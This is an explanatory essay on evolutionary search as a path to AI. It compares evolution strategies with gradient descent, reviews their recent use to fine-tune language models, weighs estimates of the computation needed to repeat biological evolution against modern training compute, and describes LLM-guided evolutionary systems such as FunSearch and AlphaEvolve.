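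Novelty search still needs a person to decide what counts as different behaviour. Comparing robots by where they end up works well in a walled maze because the walls limit where they can go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could find new places outside indefinitely, and the method did poorly. The problem would be worse in a search for novel conversation, since nearly every random string of letters is new.

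Deception can also mislead gradient-based methods in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) name it as a complication of such learning in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Deception is therefore a poor explanation of why evolutionary search lost ground to gradient descent.

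### One score for a million numbers

The best explanation is that a gradient contains far more information than a score. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes a million numbers going in, the network's parameters, and one number coming out, its total reward. If a candidate does badly, there is no way to tell from that one number which parameters to change.

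Gradient descent calculates whether to raise or lower each of a network's parameters, however many there are. The computer runs the network, measures the error, then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass, called backpropagation, takes only a few times as much computation as running the network.

An evolution strategy can estimate the same information from scores. The version that matters here starts with one list of parameters, *θ*, and makes *N* copies. It adds random noise to each copy, tests them all, and moves *θ* towards the copies that did well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimate of the gradient as

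*g* = (1 / *Nσ*) × Σ *F*(*θ* + *σεᵢ*) *εᵢ*

where *εᵢ* is the random direction for copy *i*, *σ* is the size of the noise, and *F* is the score. Suppose there are two parameters, *a* and *b*, and the score rises by 3 for each unit of *a* and by 1 for each unit of *b*. Starting from a score of zero, four tests might give:

| Change to *a* | Change to *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
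| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The search estimates the slope for *a* by reversing the sign of the score wherever *a* went down, which gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing their average, 0.3, by the size of the change, 0.1, gives the correct slope of 3. The same steps for *b* give 1. With only the last two tests, the estimates would be 2 for *a* and −2 for *b*, and the search would move *b* the wrong way. Each score combines the effects of all the parameters, and it takes many tests to separate them.

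Estimating the gradient gets harder as the number of parameters, *d*, grows. When the number of candidates, *N*, is much smaller than *d*, the correlation between the estimate and the true gradient is at most about √(*N*/*d*). A network a hundred times larger therefore needs a hundred times as many candidates to keep the same correlation. Salimans and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps required grows in proportion to *d*.

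They also replied that the difficulty depends on the problem's intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters. For example, if a model predicts a price from ten measurements, feeding it each measurement twice doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder.

Zhang and colleagues tested an evolution strategy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network of 3,274,634 parameters. With 10,000 candidates at every step, the strategy's estimates had a correlation of 3.9% with the true gradient, compared with a maximum of about 5.5% under the rule above. After 2,000 steps the network still recognised 96.99% of digits correctly, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. Errors in random directions partly cancel out over many steps, so a slight tendency in the right direction can be enough.

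But the evolution strategy had tested 20 million candidates to get there, while gradient descent needed 2,000 forward and backward passes. OpenAI reported that an evolution strategy could be up to 1,000 times slower on the same digits. Recognising digits suits gradient descent because the correct answers are known, so the computer can calculate the error exactly. Predicting the next piece of text, the first stage of training a large language model, suits it for the same reason.

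### The 2017 revival

Gradient descent has less of an advantage in reinforcement learning. No formula connects a network's parameters to whether it will win a game, so the usual methods vary the network's actions at random and estimate a gradient from the rewards. These estimates get noisier as the game gets longer, because the reward could be due to any of thousands of actions. An evolution strategy varies the parameters instead and scores the whole game, so its noise doesn't grow in this way.

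Salimans and colleagues also found an efficient way to divide the work among processors. Each processor can regenerate the others' random noise from a shared seed, so the processors send one another only scores rather than millions of parameters. With 1,440 processor cores, they took ten minutes to train a simulated human figure to walk, compared with about ten hours for a standard method on 32 cores.

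One hour of evolution on 720 cores did better than a day of the standard method on 32 cores in 23 Atari games, and worse in 28. Both used about the same amount of computing, but the evolution strategy needed three to ten times as much game play. OpenAI also reported a weakness on Montezuma's Revenge. A player pressing random buttons occasionally picks up the first key, but a network with random parameters almost never does, so all the candidates score the same.

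These results surprised specialists. According to Zhang and colleagues, people had thought evolutionary search would work poorly with more than about 10,000 parameters. But OpenAI said that, despite its name, the method had "very little to do with biological evolution". Zhang and colleagues found that when the noise was small, the method behaved almost identically to gradient descent with random errors added.

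### Fine-tuning language models, 2025 and 2026

Large language models have billions of parameters, so for several years hardly anyone tried to evolve all of them directly. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this approach to fine-tune (further train) finished models of up to eight billion parameters, with only 30 candidates at each step. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution did much better than reinforcement learning in nearly every comparison they reported.

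Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolutionary code and got a different result. Both groups compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that has a model answer each question several times and favours the answers that beat the group's average. On the two models they had in common, the percentages of Countdown problems solved were:

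| Model | Group | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6 | 15.2 |

On the Llama model, evolution scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in Abdi and colleagues' study as in Qiu's. Qiu's group had searched for good GRPO settings for each model, but the table suggests that a different setup could produce much better results. Abdi and colleagues also found GRPO slightly ahead of evolution on most other mathematics tests.

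They also found that evolution damaged abilities the model already had. As training on Countdown continued, accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10%, while it stayed steady under GRPO. After 500 steps, evolution had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. The experiment used only one model and one test of older abilities, so it provides limited evidence.

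Evolution may have an advantage over reinforcement learning when a model can make several attempts. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares the two on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. Evolution did better in every model family, apparently because it left the models with a wider range of answers.

Evolution strategies are also attractive because they need less memory than backpropagation, which has to store many intermediate results. *DART-ES* (2026) reports less time per step and less memory than GRPO, and extends the method to a model with 14 billion parameters. But time per step doesn't determine the total computation, and *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes standard evolution strategies as computationally intensive.

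Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduced the computing needed for large populations with a method called EGGROLL. A language model stores most of its parameters in large grids. Altering every entry in a 4,096 by 4,096 grid ordinarily takes nearly 17 million random numbers for each candidate. EGGROLL generates one column and one row, a total of 8,192 numbers, and multiplies them together to produce a change for every entry. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that at this width the shortcut adds about 0.1% to the sampling noise, under a simplified model of the network. With EGGROLL, Sarkar and colleagues raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7% to 33%.

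They also used evolution to train a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 candidates at each step. It predicted text slightly better than a comparison network trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size, though the two networks had different designs, so the difference may not be due to the training method alone. Evolution could therefore carry out the stage of training that gives language models most of their knowledge, but even at this tiny scale it took about 180 times as much processor time as gradient descent.

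Researchers are still studying why thirty candidates are enough to fine-tune billions of parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) finds that small random changes to a pretrained model often improve it at some task. This fits the idea of a low intrinsic dimension. The paper cites work by Morris and colleagues in which models learned mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a related finding by Liang and colleagues that the score curves sharply in only a few directions, so moving in the others does little harm.

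*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that the search moves 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one. The √(*N*/*d*) rule gives almost the same ratio for 30 candidates and seven billion parameters. The 2017 theory was right about how poor the estimates would be, but poor estimates are good enough when the search starts from a model already trained by gradient descent.

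Some researchers doubt that this will hold generally. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct evolution becomes "ineffective and unstable" in large language models unless something first narrows the search to a few relevant directions. However, the evidence on population size doesn't suggest that bigger models need more candidates. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 candidates but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models three and six times as large were less sensitive to the number. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces some failures of very small populations to how scores are rescaled, and fixes one by skipping that step.

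Even complete success with evolution strategies would do little to support the argument that evolution made minds and can do so again. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, an evolution strategy in a very large network approaches ordinary gradient-following if the noise is small enough. The method also lacks lineages, competing species and recombination of different parents. The results show that people can improve large networks using scores alone, which specialists had doubted, but gradient descent produced those networks.

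### Refuted or abandoned

Zhang and colleagues noted in 2017 that the belief that evolution was unsuited to large networks "seems to have set in" as deep learning succeeded, and that the literature did not explicitly document it. They pointed out that evolved networks had led some reinforcement-learning benchmarks in the early 2000s, but were mostly orders of magnitude smaller than later networks. Qiu and colleagues likewise blamed the neglect of evolution strategies on pessimism about whether they would scale. Both groups included people who had spent years evolving neural networks and had an interest in making this argument, but the revivals of evolutionary methods support it.

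Researchers had been wrong to dismiss neural networks without proof too. OpenAI recalled that most researchers had not considered networks trained by gradient descent promising before one achieved extremely strong results in image recognition in 2012. The abandonment of a method is therefore weaker evidence against it than a refutation would be. But once evolutionary search performed worse than gradient descent, it was no longer the practical route to AI, and researchers with limited budgets had good reason to switch even without proof that it would never catch up.

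Some artificial life researchers see deep learning as partly their own success. Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, divides AI into a camp inspired by computation and a "cybernetic" camp inspired by artificial life, and credits the second with enabling deep learning. Artificial life and deep learning did share the hope that complex behaviour would emerge from simple parts. But the historical claim is more doubtful, because researchers were working on artificial neurons in the 1940s, four decades before Langton named artificial life, and these were eventually trained by gradient descent rather than evolution.

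Hillis gave a simpler explanation in an October 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*. He said that neural networks now worked with almost exactly the algorithms people had imagined in the 1950s and 1960s. "It just required more neurons," he said. He thought the Connection Machine had increased the possible number of neurons perhaps ten-thousandfold, but that this was still too few by a factor of a thousand or a million. He was right that scale mattered enormously, but he understated the change in methods. Backpropagation came into wide use only in the 1980s, and the earlier learning rules could not train networks with many layers.

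In *Evolving an intelligence with the use of computers*, another part of the interview, Hillis said he still thought that evolving populations and parasites together could produce an intelligence, and that he could now get millions of times more computing power than before. He found it strange that nobody had tried this on the faster machines, where people had done less interesting work than on the slow ones. He didn't know whether a million times more power would be enough, because he had been "off by a million last time" and might be again.

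## Estimates of the computation needed to repeat evolution

Hillis didn't know whether a million times more computing power would be enough to evolve an intelligence. Others have tried to estimate how much would be enough, usually by calculating the computation needed to simulate the brains of all the animals that natural selection acted on. The estimates differ by many powers of ten, but even the low ones are far beyond what any computer yet built can do.

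### The argument from evolution's success

The argument that evolution shows human-level AI is feasible is older than these estimates. In 1976 Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had "clearly demonstrated" before people managed it. Chalmers later argued more generally that people should be able to do what a process without foresight did.

Flight is a good comparison for judging how much this proves. Birds show that heavier-than-air flight is possible, but nobody could have estimated the cost of an aeroplane by studying them, and successful aeroplanes did not fly by flapping their wings.

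Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution for the feasibility of AI. One is that a blind process found intelligence, so it can't be extremely hard to find, and engineers will probably find it too, by whatever method suits them. The other is that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out as much selection as our ancestors went through, so genetic algorithms will produce similar results.

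The general argument requires some reason, independent of evolution, to think that engineers are good at finding new methods. Anyone who is already confident enough in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument. The argument about genetic algorithms depends on how much computation repeating evolution would take, which Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate.

### A billion years of neurons

Engineers wouldn't have to repeat the evolution of a cell's energy supply, because computers run on electricity. Molecular evolution of that kind may have taken up much of the selection in Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom therefore considered only the last billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed.

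Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals, because testing a candidate for intelligence probably means simulating its brain. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, the total would be 10²⁴. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, to get 10²⁵. Humans add very little to the total, since there were fewer than ten million people before agriculture, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

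The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per simulated second, and a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need only one operation per neuron. To fit a billion years into one year of computing, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than real time.

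Shulman and Bostrom concluded that repeating evolution would take a computer capable of between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure is correct, since it multiplies 10²⁵ neurons by 10¹⁰ operations per neuron and a speed-up of 10⁹. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, because one operation per neuron with the same speed-up gives 10³⁴. Japan's K computer, which they used for comparison, could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second.

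At the time, ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a machine like the K computer would reach 10³¹ operations per second after a century, 10³⁴ after about 120 years and 10⁴⁴ after nearly 190.

A designer could be much more efficient than nature, however. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence and often worked against it, because large brains use energy and take time to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before its ability to learn helps it. Much of the selection went into other things, such as the continuing contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A designer could avoid some of this waste and set intelligence tests that gradually became harder.

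Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much this would save, and suggested it might be five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude (powers of ten). A saving of twenty-five orders would reduce 10³⁴ operations per second to 10⁹, which supercomputers reached in the 1980s, while a saving of five would leave the upper estimate at 10³⁹. They doubted that the savings would be large enough to make the argument about genetic algorithms work.

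Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. A physically realistic world would require much more computation, and a perfectly accurate one would be infeasible. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would have to operate in real time, so important steps in evolution might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom expected a simple artificial environment to be enough, and even better than a natural one, since its designer could make it reward abstract reasoning. Nobody had yet built such an environment, though. In PolyWorld, Yaeger's artificial ecosystem, organisms had often done well by running straight ahead.

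### Only successful planets have observers

All these estimates assume that one run would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom considered the possibility that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Our own evolution doesn't by itself rule this out, because of the observation selection effect described earlier.

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a disputed question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

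Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random draw from all the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. If you are in one of those rooms, heads is therefore a hundred times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101.

Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour possibilities in which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning the number favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the probability of heads is one half.

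With self-sampling alone, our existence is no evidence about how hard we were to evolve, because all evolved observers live on planets where evolution succeeded. With self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, since there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us if it did. Even if all the biological evidence favoured "hard" by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts self-indication should still be almost certain that intelligence evolves easily.

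This is a strong conclusion about biology to draw without evidence from animals. The same rule implies that if there is any chance that infinitely many observers like us exist, we should be certain that they do. Some philosophers accept this implication, but it is a good reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on the rule.

### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Such evidence can come from animals outside our line of descent, because our existence guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and elephants evolved intelligence separately.

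Moravec had already relied heavily on such cases in the 1970s. They are good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck, but much weaker evidence about the steps before and after. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and perhaps other lucky features that nobody has noticed. An octopus's brain might also be a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, as a chess program is on the way to general AI. No other animal has reached that level, though this might be because humans got there first and left no room for a rival.

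In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of evolution on Earth to argue that intelligence is probably rare. Biology gave no way to estimate how long intelligence usually takes to evolve, so the typical time could be far shorter or far longer than a planet stays habitable. If it were far shorter, intelligence should have appeared early in Earth's history. Instead, it took about 4 billion of the perhaps 5.5 billion years for which Earth is habitable. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably far longer, and that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck.

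But the same dates suggest that Earth didn't need luck very often. Suppose evolution must pass through several hard steps in order, each of which normally takes longer than the planet's whole habitable period. Among the few planets that complete all *n* steps, the share that finish within a fraction *f* of the available time is *f* ⁿ. Humans appeared after about 80% of Earth's time had gone:

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
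|---|---|
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

The economist Robin Hanson obtained the 21% figure for seven steps. A history with hundreds of hard steps is therefore very unlikely under this model. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was, so even a single step could greatly increase the computation needed to repeat evolution.

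Shulman and Bostrom judged that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely. That seems right for evolution after nervous systems appeared, which is probably the period that matters most to AI engineers. But this gives only modest support to any estimate based on a single run of evolution.

### Yampolskiy's search for evolved software

On 1 April 2016 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy joked on social media that Google was laying off programmers because it would evolve its software in future. Several journalists asked him for interviews. Yampolskiy could find no definitive explanation of why nobody evolved software, so he wrote *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* to provide one.

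Yampolskiy counted a program as nontrivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. Evolution also had to start from scratch and work without human help. He found no program in the literature up to 2018 that qualified. He singled out a system called AI Programmer, which took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and more than six million for one that printed "I love all humans". He called the system highly representative of published work on genetic programming, and said the problems were easy to see because it was so extreme. One example can't establish how common those problems were. A review he quoted is better evidence, since it found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

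Yampolskiy classed results such as Koza's patented controllers and rediscovered circuits as optimisation rather than programming, so he didn't count them. This is reasonable if the question is whether evolution could replace programmers, but it excludes what evolutionary methods did best. He also said nobody ran evolutionary programs for very long because they soon stopped improving. Channon ran some of his Geb populations for years, although their complexity grew only slowly.

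Yampolskiy considered many explanations, including poor fitness functions, worlds that were too simple and even an error in Darwin's theory. He settled on the amount of computation required. He quoted one estimate that counts the reading of DNA in cells as computing. If all the DNA on Earth were active at once, cells would read about 10³⁹ of its chemical letters per second, about 10²² times the processing speed of Tianhe-2, a leading Chinese supercomputer.

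He also quoted a calculation by Mahoney, who put the whole history of life at about 10⁵⁰ operations. Mahoney estimated that if the world's computers, then capable of about 10²⁰ operations per second, grew ten times as powerful every five years, they would match the speed of nature in about 2080. They would then perform 10³³ operations per second, so 10⁵⁰ operations would take about three billion years, as long as evolution itself took. Finishing in one year would require nearly fifty more years of growth.

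In his conclusion, Yampolskiy gives a somewhat different reason, that the space of working programs is "very large and discrete". Minsky made a similar complaint in 1961, that small changes to a program usually destroy it or do nothing. If Minsky was right, more computing power would help only slowly, because selection would have few useful changes to act on. We can't tell from the failure to evolve software by 2018 which obstacle mattered more, since both were present.

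### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra made six estimates of the computation required, each based on something in biology, such as the size of the brain or the length of a human childhood. She used one of them, the evolution anchor, as a ceiling on the computation required. It is the total computation done by animals' nervous systems from the first neurons to humans.

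Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her sum. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was tiny and did about as much computing as a nematode worm, with some 10²¹ such animals alive at any time. Together they performed about 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10,000 each. A billion years is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is 10⁴¹ operations. (A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but that makes little difference in a sum this rough.)

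We can compare other estimates by converting them from speeds into totals. The last row below assumes that all the world's DNA stayed active for three billion years.

| Source | What it counts | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Neurons, over a billion years | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Neurons, simulated in more or less detail | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Mahoney | Copying DNA and making RNA and proteins | 10⁵⁰ |
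| Estimate quoted by Yampolskiy | Reading all the DNA on Earth | 10⁵⁶ |

If Shulman and Bostrom's lower figure is a thousand times too low, the corrected figure is 3 × 10⁴¹, almost the same as Cotra's, because both estimates are then based on about 10²⁵ operations per second. The larger totals include simulating chemistry that an engineer could probably skip.

Cotra treated 10⁴¹ as an upper bound and thought the real requirement was probably many orders of magnitude lower. She put about 65% of her weight on three anchors based on training neural networks, and 10% on the possibility that all six anchors were too low.

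Sempere objected that Cotra's estimate includes the animals' brains but not the world they lived in. Each worm's brain is counted at 10,000 operations per second, and even a crude simulation of the surrounding soil could easily need more than that. If the soil around each worm took a million operations per second, the total would rise to about 10⁴³ operations. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* likewise argues that Cotra's bound may be vastly too low. The selection effect is another reason it may be too low, because Cotra counted only one planet. If intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a million, the expected computation needed for one success is 10⁴⁷ operations.

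These are sound objections to calling 10⁴¹ a strict upper bound on the computation needed to repeat evolution. They weaken Cotra's forecast less, because it estimates how much computation AI will need using whichever method requires the least. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method on similar grounds. It accepts most of the specific criticisms but argues that the framework is still useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

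A survey by Clarke and McCaffary found that Cotra's report was the second most cited source that people deferred to on AI timelines. In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt spent two months part-time reviewing the criticisms of its evolution anchor alone.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 review by John Crox found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which combines spending, cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms. This error affects how soon AI developers reach a given anchor, but not how much computation evolution took.

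### Fifteen orders of magnitude

By late 2026, developers could compare these estimates with the computation that capable AI systems had needed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, reported that most of the Claude language models the company released that year, including some of the most capable models anywhere, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

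*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure covers the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. A reply to that post pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Some rival models probably exceeded the figure. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

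Cotra's anchor is 10¹⁵ times Kaplan's figure and about 10¹⁴ times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. These gaps can remain large even if either number is seriously wrong. If Cotra's anchor were a million times too high, repeating evolution would still take a billion times as much computation as training a typical Claude model.

A good AI chip performs roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so running 10⁴¹ operations would take 10²⁹ joules. That is about a billion years of the world's present electricity supply. Better chips would reduce this, but to do it all on one year's supply, they would have to use less energy per operation than the theoretical minimum for erasing a single bit at room temperature.

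The forecasters of the 1990s did not have enough computing power to repeat evolution in full, and nobody has had enough since. Ray and Hillis hoped that a much smaller search would be enough, and the calculations don't rule that out. A reduction of fifteen orders of magnitude is well within the range that Shulman and Bostrom thought possible, but nobody working on evolutionary methods had shown how to achieve it.

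The calculations also explain why forecasts based on hardware made evolving a mind seem closer than it was. Farmer and Belin had asked when a computer would match one working brain. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. Training a typical Claude model took at most about a hundred times that many, and evolving the brain took about 10¹⁷ times that many.

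This comparison mostly supports Moravec and Chalmers's general argument that people could find a route to intelligence that needed less computation than evolution used. Engineers have produced very capable systems with a tiny fraction of that computation. They did this with gradient descent, which gets far more information from each test than a single score provides.

### Whether language models inherit evolution's work

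One objection is that the comparison is unfair, because language models learn from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved. On this view, the 10²⁶ operations that AI companies used are only a small addition to the 10⁴¹ that evolution took.

The reply is correct that much of the models' ability comes from human text and from tasks and tests devised by people. Without these, an untrained network would not learn to discuss history in 10²⁶ operations. The success of language models is therefore poor evidence that anyone could produce intelligence from scratch with little computation.

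Learning to predict text doesn't account for all of a model's abilities, though. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Small gaps mean little because the tests were run under differing conditions, but the scores suggest that later training added abilities that better text prediction did not. People still chose the tasks and rewards for that training.

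The reply doesn't make evolution a practical route to AI either. Someone evolving a program could also use human writing, with a fitness function that rewards candidates for predicting the next word. But gradient descent would still learn from the same writing with much less computation.

The inheritance from human writing does matter for Shulman and Bostrom's question about other planets. Language models show that once a species has written a great deal, it can make a second kind of intelligent system with fairly little computation, but they don't show how often evolution produces such a species.

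## Evolutionary search with language models, 2022 to 2026

Language models gave evolutionary search a source of sensible mutations, which it had lacked since Friedberg's experiments. A random change usually breaks a program, but a language model can read the program and its score and propose an improvement. Many proposals fail, but they often run and make sense, so selection has usable programs to choose from.

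### Mutations that make sense

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of mutation directly in *Evolution through Large Models*. Joel Lehman and his teammate Kenneth Stanley had earlier introduced novelty search. The team used a 300-million-parameter model trained on changes programmers made to code on the software-sharing site GitHub. Each change comes with a short message stating its purpose, so the model could turn a program and a message into a plausible edit.

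The test program reported whether the number of 1s among four bits was odd. The researchers planted up to five bugs in it (four misnamed variables and one wrong number), and each method had to fix them all in a single edit. Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs grew, and none of 100,000 random mutations fixed all five. This is expected if the fixes are independent. If a random edit has a one in a hundred chance of fixing each bug, for example, it has a one in ten billion chance of fixing all five. The language model sometimes fixed all five, because when it corrects one misnamed variable, it is likely to correct the others too.

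In a larger experiment, the model edited Python programs that described two-dimensional walking robots made of weights and springs. The search sorted the robots into a grid of 1,728 cells by height, width and mass. A new robot entered the grid if its cell was empty or held a robot that had not walked as far. Each run began with one simple hand-written program and tested about a million edits, and most runs filled nearly the whole grid. The model had never seen programs for this kind of robot. Training the model further on its own successful edits greatly improved the results.

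Minsky conceded in 1961 that hill-climbing might work with a different way of relating candidates to each other. A language model provides one, in which two programs are neighbours if a programmer might plausibly turn one into the other, even by rewriting twenty lines. This removes much of the flat search landscape on which Friedberg's method failed, but only where the model has learned what plausible changes look like.

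### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied the method to open mathematical problems, evolving a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines. Its best-known result concerned the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points that can be chosen from a many-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch needed millions of samples from a fairly small model, and only 4 of its 140 runs found the result, according to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026).

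Its successor evolves whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts the system may change, and supplies an evaluator, which is a program that scores each candidate. One cycle then goes as follows. The details come from an example in which the evolving program trains a network to recognise images:

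1. The system picks a parent from its archive, here a program whose network is right 86.2% of the time. It also picks some other programs as inspiration, including one that scores 79.6%.
2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and a request for an improvement.
3. The language model replies with specific edits. In the example, it enlarges the network and adds a standard technique that discourages overfitting.
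4. The system makes the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. It stores the program and its score in the archive, where the program may later become a parent.

The archive favours high-scoring programs but also preserves variety, much like the grid of robots. To save time, the evaluator can run easy tests on a new program first and continue only if it does well.

| Task | Before | With AlphaEvolve |
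|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 multiplications | 48 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Existing rule | Recovered 0.7% of computing capacity |
| Dividing up matrix calculations when training Gemini | Rule designed by experts | Calculations 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
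| Running a key part of a language model | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. For most of these problems, it evolved a program to search for the answer rather than evolving the answer directly. The matrix result came from a search program that used gradient descent and that AlphaEvolve had improved through 15 successive mutations.

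In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) was impressed by the range of problems and the savings at Google, but doubted that the matrix result mattered much. The 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. For matrices of real numbers, the method therefore needs between 50 and 144 multiplications, more than the older method's 49. For complex matrices with about a million rows, applying the method recursively ten times takes about 19% fewer multiplications than the older method. In *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, Epoch AI sets 47 as the next target and warns that more computing power might reach it without yielding any mathematical insight.

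The savings at Google are the more useful evidence, because they held up in daily operation. One of them is a small case of Good's feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But if each new model cut it by another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 models.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The version without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time, did clearly worse for the same amount of computing. So did versions with only a small language model or with no background information in the prompt. The tests covered two problems, the matrix problem and the problem of touching spheres, with three runs of each version.

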